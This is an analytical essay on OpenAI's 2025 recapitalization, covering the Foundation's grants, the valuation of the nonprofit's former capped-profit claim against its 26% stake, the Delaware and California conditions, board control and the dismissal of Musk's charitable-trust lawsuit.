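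In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) explained why the Foundation also pays for scientific data. They expect many medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as more intelligent models, and some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. One grant supports OpenADMET, a project that will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes drug molecules. Researchers could use the data to discard bad candidates before expensive clinical trials, in which about 90% of drugs fail.

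Most of the recipients the Foundation has described in detail are American. The clearest exception is its farming program. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) sets a goal of bringing forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years, mainly through their phones, to help them decide when to sow, fertilize and harvest. The program's funding works out at 60 cents per farmer, which is conceivable because sending a forecast to one more person costs little. One of the program's six organizations, AIM for Scale at the University of Notre Dame, received $10 million to work with governments in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa, according to Toler's *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*.

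The city program may also reach beyond the United States, since the Rockefeller Foundation invited proposals from around the world, but the second round of the People-First AI Fund went only to groups in the United States. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes grants to local groups, including ones that help people with housing or disability benefits. The groups may use any company's AI tools or none.

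The jobs program comes closest to the original idea of sharing AGI's profits. In May, Siddarth and Zaremba wrote in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* that society might need new ways to give people lasting claims on economic growth. They want to study public wealth funds, higher taxes on capital and "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms". The profit cap was one such mechanism, which OpenAI had adopted voluntarily and abolished seven months earlier. Studying these mechanisms doesn't really contradict that decision, since a tax could also reach OpenAI's competitors. But the Foundation is now paying for research into how the public might obtain a claim on excess returns, which the Foundation itself once held on the public's behalf.

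Not For Private Gain raised a different concern about the Foundation's spending on jobs, which is that it might cover the company's own expenses. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be paying for their own participation with company funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for the public.

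### Whether health grants serve the mission

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit should pursue health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain questioned whether the nonprofit would keep the same mission. OpenAI's mission concerns AGI, and a charity can fund Alzheimer's research without having anything to do with AGI. The worry was that a charity with a duty to make AGI go well would become a conventional medical foundation.

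The Foundation answers that curing disease is one of the main ways AGI could benefit everyone. Taylor described its work as helping people use AI to solve humanity's hardest problems and preparing society for the challenges AI brings. Not For Private Gain has largely come to agree. In September 2026 it judged all of the Foundation's announced grant areas, including life sciences, to be aligned with the mission.

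That seems right as a reading of the words. If AGI helped scientists cure Alzheimer's, it would be strange to deny that people had benefited from AGI. Some grants fit the mission better than others, though. Open datasets that AI systems need to find new drugs are closely connected to it. Relief from hospital bills is a good cause, but it has little to do with AGI.

The harder issue is whether the Foundation has its priorities right. Many governments, companies and charities already pay for medical research, while far fewer pay for independent checks on whether advanced AI is safe. Zaremba himself argued that AI companies' spending on safety was not enough and that outside institutions should test their models. The Foundation's two large life sciences research programs total at least $225 million, while Zaremba announced about $130 million for resilience. Only part of the resilience money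 is for the safety of AI models, because the program also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Someone who thinks AGI could kill billions of people might reasonably want the Foundation to spend more on AI safety than on medical research.

A cure also wouldn't automatically reach everyone. Open data makes a discovery more likely and lets more groups compete to make it, but a drug company could use the Foundation's data to develop a treatment, patent it and charge a price that most of the world can't afford.

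### Access to ChatGPT as a benefit

OpenAI also counts its products as part of what it gives the world. Taylor wrote in October 2025 that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission, including by making intelligence "a tool that everyone can benefit from". On this view, a student who gets free tutoring from ChatGPT has already received some of the promised benefit.

The benefit to consumers is real and may well exceed everything the Foundation has given away. Siddarth and Zaremba note that AI can benefit consumers through lower prices and better services, and that income statistics wouldn't capture the value of digital goods. If free tutoring saves a family $200 a year, the family is better off even though its income hasn't changed.

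But OpenAI would have a commercial reason to offer cheap products even without its promise, and its competitors offer them too. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that if making useful AI tools were enough to fulfill the mission, nothing would distinguish OpenAI from a conventional AI company. OpenAI can also raise its prices or withdraw the free version. And free tutoring would not help the student much if AGI later took over the work she was studying to do.

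## Whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit

In the recapitalization, OpenAI's nonprofit swapped a claim on everything above the caps for 26% of the stock, which pays from the first dollar. The stock is worth more if OpenAI eventually makes a moderate amount of money, and the old claim is worth more if it makes an extremely large amount.

### Where the two claims are equal

Comparing them requires a total for all the capped claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, used Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion from *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), an edition of Levine's Bloomberg column Money Stuff. Levine meant the figure only as an illustration. He did not know Microsoft's cap, so he assumed it was ten times the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested. He then calculated how much profit OpenAI would have to make before Microsoft reached that limit.

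Court records later showed that Microsoft's cap was $92 billion. By Levine's method, Microsoft would reach that cap when profits totaled about $179 billion, but employees and other investors had claims on profits well beyond that point. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, put the total for everyone at $275 billion, so Levine's guess was close, though partly by luck.

Let V be everything OpenAI ever pays its owners and C the total of the capped claims. Once V is larger than C, the old claim pays V − C. The new one pays 0.26 × V. They are equal when:

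V − C = 0.26 × V, so V = C / 0.74

If C is $272 billion, the break-even is about $368 billion, at which point either claim is worth about $96 billion to the nonprofit. If C is $1 trillion, the break-even is about $1.35 trillion.

| Total paid to owners | Old claim if caps total $272 billion | Old claim if caps total $1 trillion | 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $26 billion |
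| $200 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | Nothing | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $351 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With caps of $272 billion, the most the nonprofit can gain from the exchange is $71 billion, or 26% of that amount. Its possible loss has no limit, because it now receives 74 cents less of every dollar OpenAI pays out above the caps than it would have before the exchange.

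A cautious charity might still accept such a trade. The nonprofit had almost no other assets, and $52 billion in an ordinary outcome could pay for a great deal of research that it could not otherwise fund. It would also be hard to spend $4.73 trillion as usefully, per dollar, as the first $50 billion. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the extreme outcomes for which OpenAI had designed the cap, in which a company that owns AGI might collect much of the world's income.

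The higher threshold of $1 trillion is plausible. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and SoftBank agreed to invest up to $30 billion in 2025. With 6x caps like Microsoft's, that money alone would have added about $220 billion in claims and raised the break-even to about $665 billion. The 20% yearly increases would have raised it further, especially if they applied to every investor.

The table treats all payments as if they came at once. It leaves out the 2% of profits that the nonprofit would have received before investors reached their caps; counting that would lower the break-even by less than $10 billion. It also leaves out the dilution of the 26% stake since October 2025. Most importantly, it assumes that OpenAI would make the same amount of money under either structure, which defenders of the exchange deny.

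### How far the warrant could make up the difference

If the number of shares stays the same, the warrant pays nothing until OpenAI Group is worth more than $5 trillion. At that value, the nonprofit would be about $3.4 trillion worse off than under the old claim, if the caps totaled $272 billion.

Above $5 trillion, the warrant does help. Its value in the Foundation's tax filing suggests, very roughly, that the warrant covers shares equal to 10% to 25% of the company's 2025 total. If OpenAI Group were worth $10 trillion, a warrant of that size would raise the Foundation's total from $2.6 trillion to between $2.9 trillion and $3.3 trillion. The old claim would have paid $9.7 trillion at the same valuation.

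Even a much larger warrant could not close this gap, because it pays only while the other shareholders' 74% is worth more than $3.7 trillion, ten times its starting value. At a company value of $10 trillion, the Foundation could therefore get at most $6.3 trillion, however many shares the warrant covered. To restore most of the old claim, OpenAI would have had to set a much lower trigger.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reached a similar verdict in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. He judged the deal a win on governance compared with OpenAI's earlier proposal, but an enormous loss on the profit caps, and he thought the warrant reduced that loss only slightly.

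### The first valuations

When OpenAI first discussed a conversion in 2024, reports suggested that the nonprofit would get a stake worth about $37.5 billion, or 24% of the company's $157 billion valuation. That is close to the percentage the nonprofit eventually received, but under the 2024 plan it would also have lost control of the business. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because the terms of its claim were secret.

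OpenAI's nonprofit stated in a tax return that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit program at UCLA's law school, took this to mean that it was probably entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits, which would limit its share of the $157 billion valuation to $78.5 billion.

This was a sensible inference from very little information, but a single percentage does not describe the old claim well, because the nonprofit's share could range from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the size of the profits.

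Chan Loui also had to work with a threshold that was probably much too high. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, she assumed that Microsoft could receive 100 times its investment, so investors would take more than $1 trillion before the nonprofit got anything. Wiblin had heard estimates from $200 billion to $1 trillion. The ​actual multiples were 20x and 6x, as came out in Musk's lawsuit. Much of the early debate therefore made the nonprofit's claim look more remote than it was.

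In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The economist Luigi Zingales, in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), called the bid a work of genius because a serious board would have trouble accepting less from anyone else. Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, so he had reasons to raise the price whether or not he wanted to buy. The board could also refuse him on the ground that he would be a bad owner. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, which otherwise doubted the board's independence, described this as a pretty good excuse for turning down the extra money. In October the nonprofit received a stake worth about $130 billion, more than Musk's bid, though the company's valuation had also roughly tripled in a year.

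Zingales proposed a different way to work out a fair amount, which would have given the charity all the value OpenAI had already created plus some fraction of whatever new investment would add. Chan Loui reasoned in support of such a claim that the nonprofit had supplied the original money, employees and technology, so everything that came later grew out of its assets. But Zingales set aside the investors' claims to simplify the problem. Investors had bought the right to be paid first, and a fair exchange had to give them something for it.

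### What Microsoft's and OpenAI's bankers argued

Microsoft hired Morgan Stanley and OpenAI hired Goldman Sachs to argue over how much stock Microsoft should get. Microsoft's share of the profits shrank as the total grew, so Levine predicted in 2024 that Microsoft's bankers would argue that OpenAI would not earn very much, while OpenAI's bankers would argue that its profits would be astronomical.

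The court filings that GeekWire read fit his prediction. Morgan Stanley valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs valued it at $353 billion. These figures are for the whole company, not the nonprofit's stake. But the order of payment and Microsoft's $92 billion cap make it possible to work out roughly what each valuation implied, if OpenAI paid out exactly that much:

| Valuation of OpenAI | Microsoft's share | Nonprofit's share |
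|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, $122 billion to $177 billion | About 52% | About 2% |
| Goldman Sachs, $353 billion | 26% | 23% |

The companies' preliminary agreement gave Microsoft 32.5%, much closer to Goldman's number. New investment later diluted that stake to 27%. The nonprofit's 26% is slightly more than even Goldman's valuation implied. On this simple calculation, the exchange looks fair or a little generous to the nonprofit.

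The calculation is too simple, though, because a valuation is closer to an average of many possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood, than to a forecast of one. Wiblin gave an extreme example: if OpenAI had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the old claim would be worth about $1 trillion. Greater uncertainty about OpenAI's future made the old claim worth more compared with ordinary stock, and few companies have had a more uncertain future.

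### How much the nonprofit lost

By the time OpenAI completed the exchange, investors were valuing it at $500 billion. Altman said in a deposition that he would not argue with that figure, because a willing buyer and a willing seller had agreed on it.

A right to everything above a threshold works much like an option, so the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula can give a rough value for the old claim at that price. The estimates below assume that OpenAI pays out all its money after ten years and that the interest rate is 4%. They use three thresholds and two guesses about how much the company's value swings in a year.

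| Total of the capped claims | Old claim with 40% swings | Old claim with 60% swings |
|---|---|---|
| $272 billion | $359 billion | $404 billion |
| $1 trillion | $198 billion | $303 billion |
| $272 billion, rising 20% a year to $1.7 trillion | $134 billion | $254 billion |

In exchange, the nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion and a warrant probably worth about $27 billion, for a total of about $157 billion. It therefore lost value in five of the six cases, with results ranging from a gain of about $23 billion to a loss of about $247 billion. The individual figures are very rough, but they show how much the result depends on the threshold and the 20% rule, neither of which OpenAI has explained publicly.

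Mowshowitz called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history. He put the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and saw a plausible case for over $500 billion. His lower figure roughly matches the largest loss in the table, so it requires a low threshold and very large swings in value.

His higher figure cannot be right at a valuation of $500 billion. Even if the nonprofit had owned the entire company, it could have lost at most $343 billion, the difference between $500 billion and what it received. Mowshowitz first thought the $500 billion excluded the nonprofit's share. He corrected the mistake and apologized, but the corrected article still includes his estimates of the loss. A loss of about $500 billion would make more sense if OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the valuation at which he expected it to go public. The nonprofit's old claim would then have been worth at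 least $728 billion if the caps totaled $272 billion, compared with $260 billion for 26% of the stock.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, estimated more cautiously that humanity had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars". This estimate is believable because its range is so wide.

Mowshowitz also suspected that Microsoft had received extra shares at the nonprofit's expense. He reasoned that if 32.5% was Microsoft's share before counting the nonprofit, it should have fallen to 24% once the nonprofit received its 26%, but Microsoft ended up with 27%. According to GeekWire, however, Microsoft's share fell from 32.5% to 27% because SoftBank and others bought new stock.

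A better reason for suspicion is that Microsoft's new stock was worth more on paper than the most its capped claims could have paid that year. Some of the extra value probably came from the nonprofit, although Microsoft also gave up other rights in the deal and its caps would have kept rising.

### Whether a smaller share of a larger company was worth more

All these estimates assume that OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion if it had kept its caps. OpenAI's defenders reply that investors paid that price because they expected it to become a normal company. One reader told Mowshowitz that without the conversion, all of OpenAI would have been worth less than the nonprofit's 26% stake.

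Astral Codex Ten explains the logic with invented numbers. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under an awkward nonprofit structure and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. Those shares are worth $40 billion once the deal is done, so the nonprofit gains $10 billion even though it owns a smaller share, and the new company's other owners gain $60 billion.

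The argument is valid, and it applies to any outcome in which the caps would have held OpenAI back. The better OpenAI would have done with the caps, the more it must grow under the new structure for the nonprofit to come out ahead. If OpenAI would have paid out $400 billion with the caps, which total $272 billion, the new structure has to raise that to more than $492 billion. If it would have paid out $1 trillion, the new structure has to raise that to more than $2.8 trillion.

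The same option formula shows how much the exchange had to raise OpenAI's value in 2025 to be fair. With 40% swings and caps of $272 billion, the exchange was fair if OpenAI would otherwise have been worth at most about $272 billion, a little over half the actual price. With caps of $1 trillion, the threshold is about $435 billion, a more plausible value for OpenAI without the exchange.

There is no good public evidence of what the difference was. Investors clearly preferred the new structure, but they were paying partly for money that the nonprofit would no longer receive. Ordinary stock makes the company as a whole more valuable only if it helps the company earn more, for example by letting it raise money it could not otherwise get or hire better engineers.

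### Whether OpenAI needed to convert to raise money

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its unusual governance, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The article also notes that Bloomberg had described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than OpenAI was willing to take.

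Both could be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others offered more than enough. Those who did invest had been promised a new structure within two years or their money back with interest, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they would have accepted the old one permanently.

Zingales was skeptical for a different reason. He saw little for investors to object to in a cap of 100 times their investment, and he suspected that they really wanted to be free of the nonprofit's control. Chan Loui agreed that OpenAI had been raising plenty of money with the 100x cap. But only the first investors had that cap. Microsoft's 2023 investment had a 6x cap, which is a much more serious limit on an investment that may well fail. And when OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control after all, SoftBank's finance chief said that, for SoftBank, "nothing has really changed". This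 suggests that the caps mattered more to investors than Zingales thought.

Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped returns. He objected that OpenAI also removed the caps on money it had already received, giving past investors hundreds of billions of dollars and getting nothing in return.

Suppose OpenAI had kept the old caps, totaling $272 billion, and sold new investors an uncapped 20% of everything above that amount. If it eventually paid out $1 trillion, the old investors would receive the full $272 billion they were originally promised, the new investors about $146 billion, and the nonprofit about $582 billion, more than twice what its 26% would pay.

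Levine had also written that OpenAI did not have to give Microsoft ordinary stock. It could become a for-profit company and still owe Microsoft a complicated share of its profits. He thought this would be messy and make new stock hard to sell, because buyers would first have to work out what Microsoft's claim was worth. New investors would also be paid only after $272 billion of older claims. They could have demanded a lower price or a larger share to make up for this, which would have cost the nonprofit something, though probably less than removing every cap.

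The larger obstacle was Microsoft's veto. With SoftBank's deadline approaching, OpenAI may have had no practical way to leave Microsoft's caps in place. That is a good explanation of what OpenAI did but a weak defense of it, because OpenAI had itself accepted the deadline, and the nonprofit's board was supposed to protect the nonprofit from being harmed by such a decision.

Mowshowitz dismissed the related argument that OpenAI had to convert or return investors' money. He wrote that people who had bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly ask for a refund when the company was worth $500 billion. This is less convincing than his point about the old caps, because the $500 billion valuation was based on the assumption that the conversion would go ahead. If it had failed, investors would have compared a refund with what their stakes in an unconverted OpenAI were worth, and some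 might well have taken the refund.

OpenAI had a strong case for offering new investors ordinary stock, but a much weaker one for giving uncapped stock to everyone who already had a capped claim. The nonprofit probably received less than its old claim was worth, unless the caps were greatly reducing OpenAI's value or the real threshold had risen far above $272 billion.

### Whether control had to be paid for separately

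Under OpenAI's 2024 plan, the nonprofit would also have given up control of the business, and lawyers disagreed about whether it had to be compensated separately for that. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, told Transformer that the law did not require a separate payment for control. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control and the company's dedication to charitable purposes.

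Buyers of ordinary companies usually pay 20% to 40% more for a controlling stake, according to Wiblin's interview. On a stake of $37.5 billion, this would have added $7.5 billion to $15 billion. Chan Loui understood that the nonprofit's lawyers agreed the nonprofit should receive such a premium. Wiblin thought the usual percentages were far too low for a company that might build AGI, since governments and technology companies would bid enormous sums to control it. He also doubted that any amount of money could replace control, because a charity whose mission is to make AGI go well can do more by directing the company that builds it than by making grants.

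The dispute mostly stopped mattering in May 2025, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Mowshowitz was angry about the money, but he thought the new control rights were about as good as one could hope for and, if they lasted, more important than the nonprofit's share of the profits.

The nonprofit still gave some things up, including the rule that put its mission ahead of profit in every decision. It may also have lost a special claim on the profits from AGI. Chan Loui told Wiblin that under the old terms, Microsoft and other investors would have had no share in those profits once OpenAI reached AGI. If she was right, the nonprofit might not have had to wait for investors to reach their caps, and its old claim was worth more than any of the estimates above. But the contracts are not public, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to deny that OpenAI had reached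 AGI.

In return, the nonprofit received stock and a right to free help from OpenAI Group. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group must provide the staff, research and AI models that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This help could be very valuable to a charity that wants to use AI to study diseases, but nobody has published an estimate of its value or of what the nonprofit lost.

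### What the two states accepted

The best evidence for OpenAI's side is that two attorneys general reviewed the exchange and let it go ahead. The Delaware Department of Justice spent over a year on its review and hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. One of the department's three stated aims was to make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Moelis could presumably see the contracts, the real caps and the full terms of the warrant, none of which outside critics had.

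But Delaware did not publish Moelis's analysis or say what the old claim was worth. Its list of the commitments it obtained from OpenAI covers control, safety and access to technology, but not the size of the nonprofit's stake. Delaware's statement that it does not object is also weaker than a finding that the nonprofit got the best deal available.

California's approval is weaker evidence that the exchange was fair. In its agreement with OpenAI, the state listed as one of the things it relied on that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. But the state said it was relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the exchange being judged fair.

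Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether the exchange was fair either. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026), his expert C. Paul Wazzan calculated damages of $79 billion to $134 billion, but this was what Musk claimed from OpenAI and Microsoft, not what the nonprofit lost in the exchange. The National Law Review notes that the jury did not reach the merits of his claims because it found that he had sued too late.

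## Who could enforce the promise

To enforce a promise in an American court, a person needs standing, which roughly means having their own legal interest in the dispute. People who merely hope to benefit from a charity usually don't have it. OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity, about eight billion people, and its directors would face constant lawsuits if any of them could sue. The law therefore leaves enforcement mainly to state attorneys general, the charity's own directors and sometimes its donors. Since October 2025, OpenAI Group's shareholders have had limited rights too.

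### Why two states had a say

If managers give away a company's property, its shareholders have a reason to sue. A charity has no shareholders, so a state attorney general acts for the people the charity exists to help. The charity's directors must use its property for its stated purpose, and the attorney general can investigate them and take them to court if they don't.

Delaware has this power because OpenAI's nonprofit incorporated there. California has it under a statute on charitable trusts, which also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. According to the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, the statute gives that office primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and making sure charities follow their founding documents.

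*Not for Private Gain* argued that the nonprofit's directors owe the public a special duty under Delaware law, which both attorneys general could enforce. It also argued that any action that clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets would be *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's legal powers, and would not bind the corporation even if directors with no personal stake had approved it. If this is right, the attorneys general could have stopped the restructuring altogether.

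No court ruled on that argument. When OpenAI answered a similar petition in May 2025, it told California that it was complying fully with its legal obligations. It did not address some of the legal arguments in detail, including those about the scope of the attorney general's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans came out. By January 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was asking OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of its charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In a press release, the Delaware Department of Justice, which has an interest in taking credit, attributed this to "engagement and prompting"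 by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI also said it made the decision after talks with the two offices.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Neither state sued. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, 2025, after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. California's memorandum, dated a day earlier, is a signed agreement in which Bonta undertook not to object if what OpenAI had told him was accurate. The terms overlap a good deal:

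| Subject | Delaware's announced conditions | California's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Same, as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock |
| Safety and security issues | The company's directors may consider only the mission | Same |
| Safety and Security Committee | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release | Same, and a contract gives it an approval right over the company's safety-related actions |
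| Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board | At least two within a year, including the committee's chair | The chair and at least one other current director within a year |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes |
| Regular oversight | None listed | Meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and company executives every quarter |
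| Share of profits for the public | None | None |

The Safety and Security Committee has the strongest specific power on this list. It can make OpenAI hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

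California's terms would be easier to enforce. The parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI's nonprofit gives notice of a major change, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense. He also reserved all his rights, so he could reopen the question if OpenAI had left out something important.

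He may be using some of those rights. In July 2026, Bracy (2026) and co-author Orson Aguilar reported in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in answer to a public records request. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of the company. They did not say what the investigation covered.

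The right to notice gives California limited power. The nonprofit must warn the state before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state, but it doesn't need permission. An attorney general who objected to the change would have three weeks to go to court or persuade OpenAI to drop it, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have been preparing for months.

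The concern about headquarters is also a little odd in an agreement on behalf of humanity. The memorandum has several paragraphs on OpenAI's jobs, tax payments and economic value to California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the promise to stay in the state among Bonta's main achievements, next to safety and the proper use of charitable assets. Californians elect Bonta, so he has good reason to care about jobs there, but a farmer in Kenya has the same claim on OpenAI's mission as a programmer in San Francisco and gains nothing from the location of its offices.

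### Safety terms without a profit-sharing term

Neither state's terms contain a rule for sharing OpenAI's gains. Suppose OpenAI Group issues so much new stock over the next decade that the Foundation's share falls to 10%. Under the memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's approval to issue most kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors, but not to issue stock that only dilutes the Foundation's claim on profits. Or suppose the Foundation keeps its stock for thirty years and gives away very little. Its directors have promised California that it will carry out its charitable purpose, but they have not promised that it will give a certain amount or give by a certain date.

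A few terms help the public indirectly. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free staff time and technology, and publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. California can also ask about grants at its regular meetings with the Foundation's directors.

The attorneys general can still protect what the Foundation already owns. If the Foundation sold $10 billion of stock to a director's friend for $5 billion, they could sue under ordinary charity law, without relying on the memorandum. This is valuable protection against self-dealing, but it covers only whatever assets the charity has and does not entitle the public to any particular share of OpenAI's success.

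If OpenAI had agreed to a minimum, such as a 20% share for the Foundation or yearly giving of 5% of its assets, California could have enforced it in San Francisco. Jennings did seek fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, but this concerned what it received in the exchange. Neither she nor Bonta has said publicly whether they asked for the nonprofit to be guaranteed a share from then on.

### The nonprofit's board

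The Foundation's directors could act faster than any attorney general. Their power over OpenAI Group comes from the Foundation's Class N common stock, which is separate from its 26% stake. This stock lets the Foundation appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell most of its assets, amend its governance guidelines or weaken the Class N rights.

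Because the two holdings are separate, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the company's board, as Bracy and Aguilar point out. This makes it much safer for the Foundation to fund grants by selling stock. But if it kept only its Class N stock, it would run one of the world's most valuable companies on humanity's behalf without being entitled to a normal shareholder's portion of the profits.

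The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. Under the memorandum, the board alone makes that decision, but giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice to California.

The main doubt about the board is whether it would ever use its power against the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly too strong, since the board fired Altman in November 2023. But he was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Later directors could reasonably conclude that using this power would put their own seats at risk.

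The overlap between the two boards is another problem. California and Delaware require only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, and they gave OpenAI until October 2026 to arrange this. The others may serve on both boards. If the Foundation wanted better terms from OpenAI Group, such as a higher price for stock it was selling back to the company, many of the same people would be negotiating on both sides.

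OpenAI has promised that a majority of the company's directors will be independent of its management, and that anyone who serves on both boards will take yearly training on their duties to each. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer will give the training. It may well help directors who want to do the right thing and aren't sure what it is, but it won't have much effect on a director who thinks that whatever makes OpenAI richer must be good for humanity.

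Even a determined Foundation board probably couldn't restore the old division of profits. It could replace the company's directors, but the new ones would still owe duties to all the shareholders. If they paid the Foundation everything above some limit and gave Microsoft none of it, Microsoft would sue and very likely win, because its stock now entitles it to the same payment per share. Until October 2025, the nonprofit had a contractual right to the excess that the board could have defended, but the board approved the exchange, which California had made a condition of not objecting.

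### Donors and the Musk lawsuit

Donors have a more personal grievance than the rest of the public because they were asked to give money for a stated purpose. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024. His case became the most serious attempt so far to have a court decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

The court narrowed Musk's case early on. In November 2024 he asked it to block an early version of the restructuring, arguing that the attorneys general had not approved it and might never do so. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. According to a filing in which OpenAI (2026) opposed his later requests, she also dismissed the claims he had brought for the nonprofit's benefit, ruling that he lacked standing to seek remedies on its behalf. California's attorney general, who had the power to act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, declined in April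 2025 to join the suit.

This left Musk with claims about his own donations, mainly breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it that way. Musk said he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business worth $800 billion.

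In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject this claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to pursue it and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Ten days later, OpenAI signed the memorandum with California, which supervises it as a charity. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI accepted that the state could police its charitable purpose, but denied that Musk's gifts had come with terms of their own that he could enforce.

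Musk and OpenAI were still arguing about donors' rights during the trial. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk's lawyers relied on a statute that they said allows a donor to sue if a charity solicited his gifts and then misused them. A ruling for Musk could have let donors enforce charities' promises, at least when the charity had solicited their gifts.

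The judge never had to decide the point. Claims for breach of charitable trust have a three-year time limit, so Musk could not rely on a breach he knew or should have known about before August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains how each side dated the breach. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps.

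The profit cap therefore mattered to the case as evidence of when Musk should have realized that something was wrong. His version was inaccurate in one respect, because the 2023 agreement only loosened the caps. OpenAI did not abolish them until October 2025, more than a year after he sued.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach, for the same reason.

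OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the decision was substantive, not technical, because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, emphasized that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust. Molo is right about that, though Savitt may also be right about Musk's motives. The jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, which was about the time limit, and no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors.

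The result creates a problem for donors to a charity that changes in stages. A donor who sues at the first change may be told that no harm has occurred yet, since in OpenAI's case the cap was still in place to protect the public, but if she waits until that protection weakens, she may be too late. The jury may have disbelieved Musk about what he knew and when, which would be a problem with his case more than with the law. Still, a series of small changes over six years is hard to challenge under a three-year limit.

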